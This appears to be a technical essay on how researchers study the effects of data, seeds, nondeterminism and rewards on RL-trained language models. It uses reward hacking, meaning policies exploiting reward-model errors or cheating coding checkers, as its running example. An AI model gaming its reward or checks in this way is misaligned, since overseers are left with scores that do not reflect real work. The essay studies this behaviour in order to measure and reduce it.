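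Ten RL runs that share one reward model might agree because they all exploit the same mistake in it, and using another reward model trained on the same preferences might change all ten results. To study the effects of preference data, researchers have to retrain the reward model as well as the policy, ideally from more than one pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging several reward models reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it, because all the models shared some errors.

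The later refusal study also found that a new pretraining run matters more than a new fine-tuning seed. But Chang and colleagues note that earlier work on BERT found the opposite for ordinary task predictions.

### Why comparing model families rarely isolates architecture

Qwen, Llama, OLMo and GPT-OSS models differ in architecture, pretraining data, vocabulary, training schedule and earlier fine-tuning. Developers usually release only one pretraining run of each model, so a comparison between two families has a sample size of one per family, however many RL seeds the researcher runs. Running more seeds can establish that two checkpoints respond differently to the same reward, but not which of the differences between them is responsible.

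Changing only the data, as OctoThinker did with Llama, can show that an architecture doesn't make a behaviour impossible, but not that it has no effect on it. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to pretrain both designs several times on the same text, then apply the same RL recipe to every copy. They would also need to tune the learning rate for each design, since a shared value may suit one better than the other.

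### What a seed does not control

Repeating a run with the same seed does not always repeat the result. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can matter:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A language model performs an enormous number of such additions. If rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, everything after that token can change too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

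Several parts of an RL system can change the arithmetic or its order without any change of seed:

- **Batch size.** GPU programs often add numbers in a different order when they process more or fewer texts at once. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason for varying answers from model servers.
- **Low-level routines.** Software may choose a different routine depending on the hardware or number format, as *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, a tiny difference can also switch the token to another sub-network.
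- **The number of GPUs.** Splitting the same model over more or fewer GPUs can alter its outputs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).
- **Scheduling.** Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, list the order in which rollout requests arrive and the server that handles each one. For agents that use tools, the time a tool takes can change that order, so their software cannot exactly reproduce such runs.

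Differences in the order of GPU arithmetic can matter as much as the seed. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) used PPO to train small networks to choose investments. Repeated runs with one seed on one device produced test returns that covered 70% of the range across 100 seeds. These runs started from identical weights, and only the order of the GPU arithmetic could vary.

Chang and colleagues repeated one language model pretraining run twice, with the same initial weights and data order. Models built on these copies had refusal patterns that correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different pretraining seeds on the same data. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. Sharing the trained weights, rather than the seed that produced them, made two models similar.

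Other repeated runs match exactly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a classifier that gave the same probabilities on all 1,709 test examples after retraining with full fine-tuning. Retraining another classifier with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, changed 132 predicted labels. Runs that differ numerically can still reach similar results. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs with different seeds trained a model to locate items on computer screens, and their scores were within 0.9 points of one another on every benchmark.

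Numerical differences can also affect a run systematically. Many RL systems generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy then learns from samples that came from a slightly different policy. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but training was smooth with a correction or when the two programs matched exactly. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, almost eliminated the mismatch in another system but saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps, which is too short a run to rule out an effect later in training. A software update could still cause a difference that a researcher mistakenly attributes to new data.

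Developers can make some RL runs exactly repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves. Making the runs repeatable slowed text generation by about 34%, and in Jiang's system each training step took 25% longer. Exact repetition helps a researcher find bugs and test the effect of changing one thing. It doesn't narrow the distribution of outcomes, because it only reproduces one sample from it.

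### Branching runs from a midpoint

When some runs of the same setup produce models that cheat and others don't, a researcher can find out when each outcome became settled by saving a run partway through and continuing it several times with different seeds. If every continuation ends the same way, the outcome was probably settled by the time of the save. If about half of them produce models that cheat, the outcome was still largely open at that point.

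Let q_t be the probability that a run ends up cheating, given its exact state at step t, and let p be the overall probability for the recipe. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(q_t) + \mathbb{E}[\,q_t(1-q_t)\,]$$

The first part of the variance comes from differences between the saved states, and the second comes from randomness later in training. Suppose that half of all runs end up cheating. At step 50, runs continued from any saved state might have a 50% chance of cheating, so the saved states explain none of the variance. By step 100, the chance might be 90% for half the states and 10% for the others. The variance of these chances, Var(q_t), is then 0.16 out of a total of 0.25, so the saved states explain 64% of the variance.

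Running only a few continuations makes this share look larger than it is. With ten from each state, sampling noise alone would make about 10% of the variance appear settled even if none was. The LeetCode runs that researchers extended from 400 to 800 steps suggest that the outcomes were settled by step 400, but each run had only one continuation.

A branch has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past updates, and losing them changes the training that follows. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) branches RL runs of Qwen and OLMo models that play the Countdown number game. The program restores the weights and Adam's averages, keeps the prompts in the same order, and stops if any optimiser state is missing. The researchers also checked that an unchanged branch reproduced the original run exactly.

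For pretraining, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) pairs a parent run with a branch that sees the remaining data in a different order and compares the pair with two fully independent runs. The comparison shows how much of the usual difference between runs can still develop after the branch point.

Branching alone shows when an outcome was settled. To find out what settled it, the researcher has to change something at the branch. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) trains three pairs of branches from each checkpoint. Both branches in a pair get identical batches, but one has its weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) tripled for 200 steps. In RL, the two branches could share prompts but not rollouts.

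### Holding the rollouts fixed

Suppose a coding model discovers a hack at step 100, and hundreds of later rollouts repeat it. One could test whether the first hack caused the model to cheat by removing that rollout's update and training again on the same later rollouts. The model would probably still learn to cheat, since those rollouts still contain the hack. But this test can miss the first hack's effect, because without that update the model might never have produced the later hacks.

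*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes "replay", which trains the changed model on the stored later data, from letting that model collect its own data. The earlier experiment was a form of replay because both OLMo-2 checkpoints used the same set of rollouts, so it could not show how far they would diverge while generating their own rollouts.

For a small change in the weight given to one rollout, Rege shows that

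$$\text{full effect} = \text{average replay effect} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

Here c is a possible sequence of later training data, Q̇(c) is how quickly its probability changes, and F(c) is the final behaviour it leads to. With a fixed dataset the sum is zero, because the later data don't depend on the model. In RL the sum can outweigh the replay effect. Rege proves that in a choice between two actions over just two rounds, replay can make an observation appear to have worsened the final policy when its full effect was to improve it. In general, you can't recover the full effect even if you know the replay effect for every possible sequence.

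Stored data can be enough if the model influences later data only through its own choices, and the probabilities of those choices are known. RL with a fixed prompt order and an automatic checker seems to qualify. A researcher could reweight each stored sequence of rollouts by how much more or less likely the changed policy would be to produce it. In practice, the weights would soon become useless. If the change shifts each token's probability by about 1% in a random direction, one step with 256 rollouts of 500 tokens would typically change the weight by a factor of about 36.

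Rege also proves that replay is accurate when the learning rate is small and the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The proof doesn't cover a rare hack, because its probability starts very close to 0. The more reliable test is to branch the run just before the hack, remove the hack in some continuations and let every continuation generate its own rollouts.

Studying one round of training at a time takes less computation. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the direction in which each training record pushes the weights with the direction that would strengthen a chosen behaviour. In their PPO experiments, the most harmful records tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, and filtering out harmful records improved training. This comparison can show which records strengthened a behaviour in that round, but not how the update changed the data in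 later rounds.

### How data change the whole distribution

Suppose that every model trained on one dataset cheats on 40% of problems, while half the models trained on another cheat on 80% and half never cheat. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of a training example z so that it can capture such a difference:

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_D,\; P_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

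P_D is the distribution of some measurement, such as the cheating rate, over repeated training on dataset D. The other distribution comes from training without z, and Δ is a chosen measure of the difference between them. For the two datasets above, Δ is zero if it compares averages and 40 points if it compares standard deviations. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is also 40 points.

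In a small regression experiment, removing one example changed the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the average only modestly but made the models from repeated runs disagree much more. The definition also helps explain why it is so hard to predict the result of deleting a single example and retraining. The effect is tiny, and the randomness of training hides it.

Retraining for every example would be too expensive, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues train a set of models once and estimate how each would shift. An influence function approximates the new weights as

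$$\theta_{D\setminus z} \approx \theta_D + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z(\theta_D)$$

where N is the number of examples, ∇ℓ_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. Applying this to every model gives an estimate of the new distribution. The tests used small supervised networks, with data on concrete strength and handwritten digits.

The definition applies directly to RL, where z could be a prompt, a document from an earlier stage or a term in the reward. The estimates are harder to apply because they assume a fixed dataset, which leaves out changes in later rollouts. If chance settled early in training which runs would cheat, a small shift in each finished model is also unlikely to show how the share of cheating runs would change. For now, actually repeating the runs is the safer way to measure that share.

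### Finding what a reward favours

A researcher can also inspect the training signal before training starts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) do this for preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, then run statistical tests to find which features are more common in the preferred or the rejected responses. A feature such as flattery or heavy formatting may predict the preferred response even though nobody meant to reward it.

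Their theory starts from the same ideal KL-penalised policy as earlier. If the reward is a sum of independent contributions from different features, each contribution multiplies the probability of an output separately. Removing one unwanted contribution should then leave the others in place. For a feature u with score s_u, the simplest correction is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s_u(x,y)$$

where λ sets its strength. The researchers also tried filtering the data, inoculation prompting, and shifting the model's internal activity towards the trait so that training has less reason to add it.

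To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and formality in Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote responses to 5% of prompts in the supervised data and added preference pairs favouring the trait for 5% of prompts in the DPO data. The model learned each trait from these changes, and the interventions then substantially reduced it. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole response. Because the researchers had planted the traits, they knew the cause in advance, which is rarely true of real data.

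A feature that predicts preference is only a candidate cause until someone removes it and retrains, preferably several times. In RL, a researcher could compare high- and low-reward rollouts from the starting policy in the same way. They would need to repeat the comparison during training, because a hack absent from the first rollouts may dominate later ones. The comparison would also miss anything the reward ignores, such as the quotation mark style that took over in one of the format experiments.
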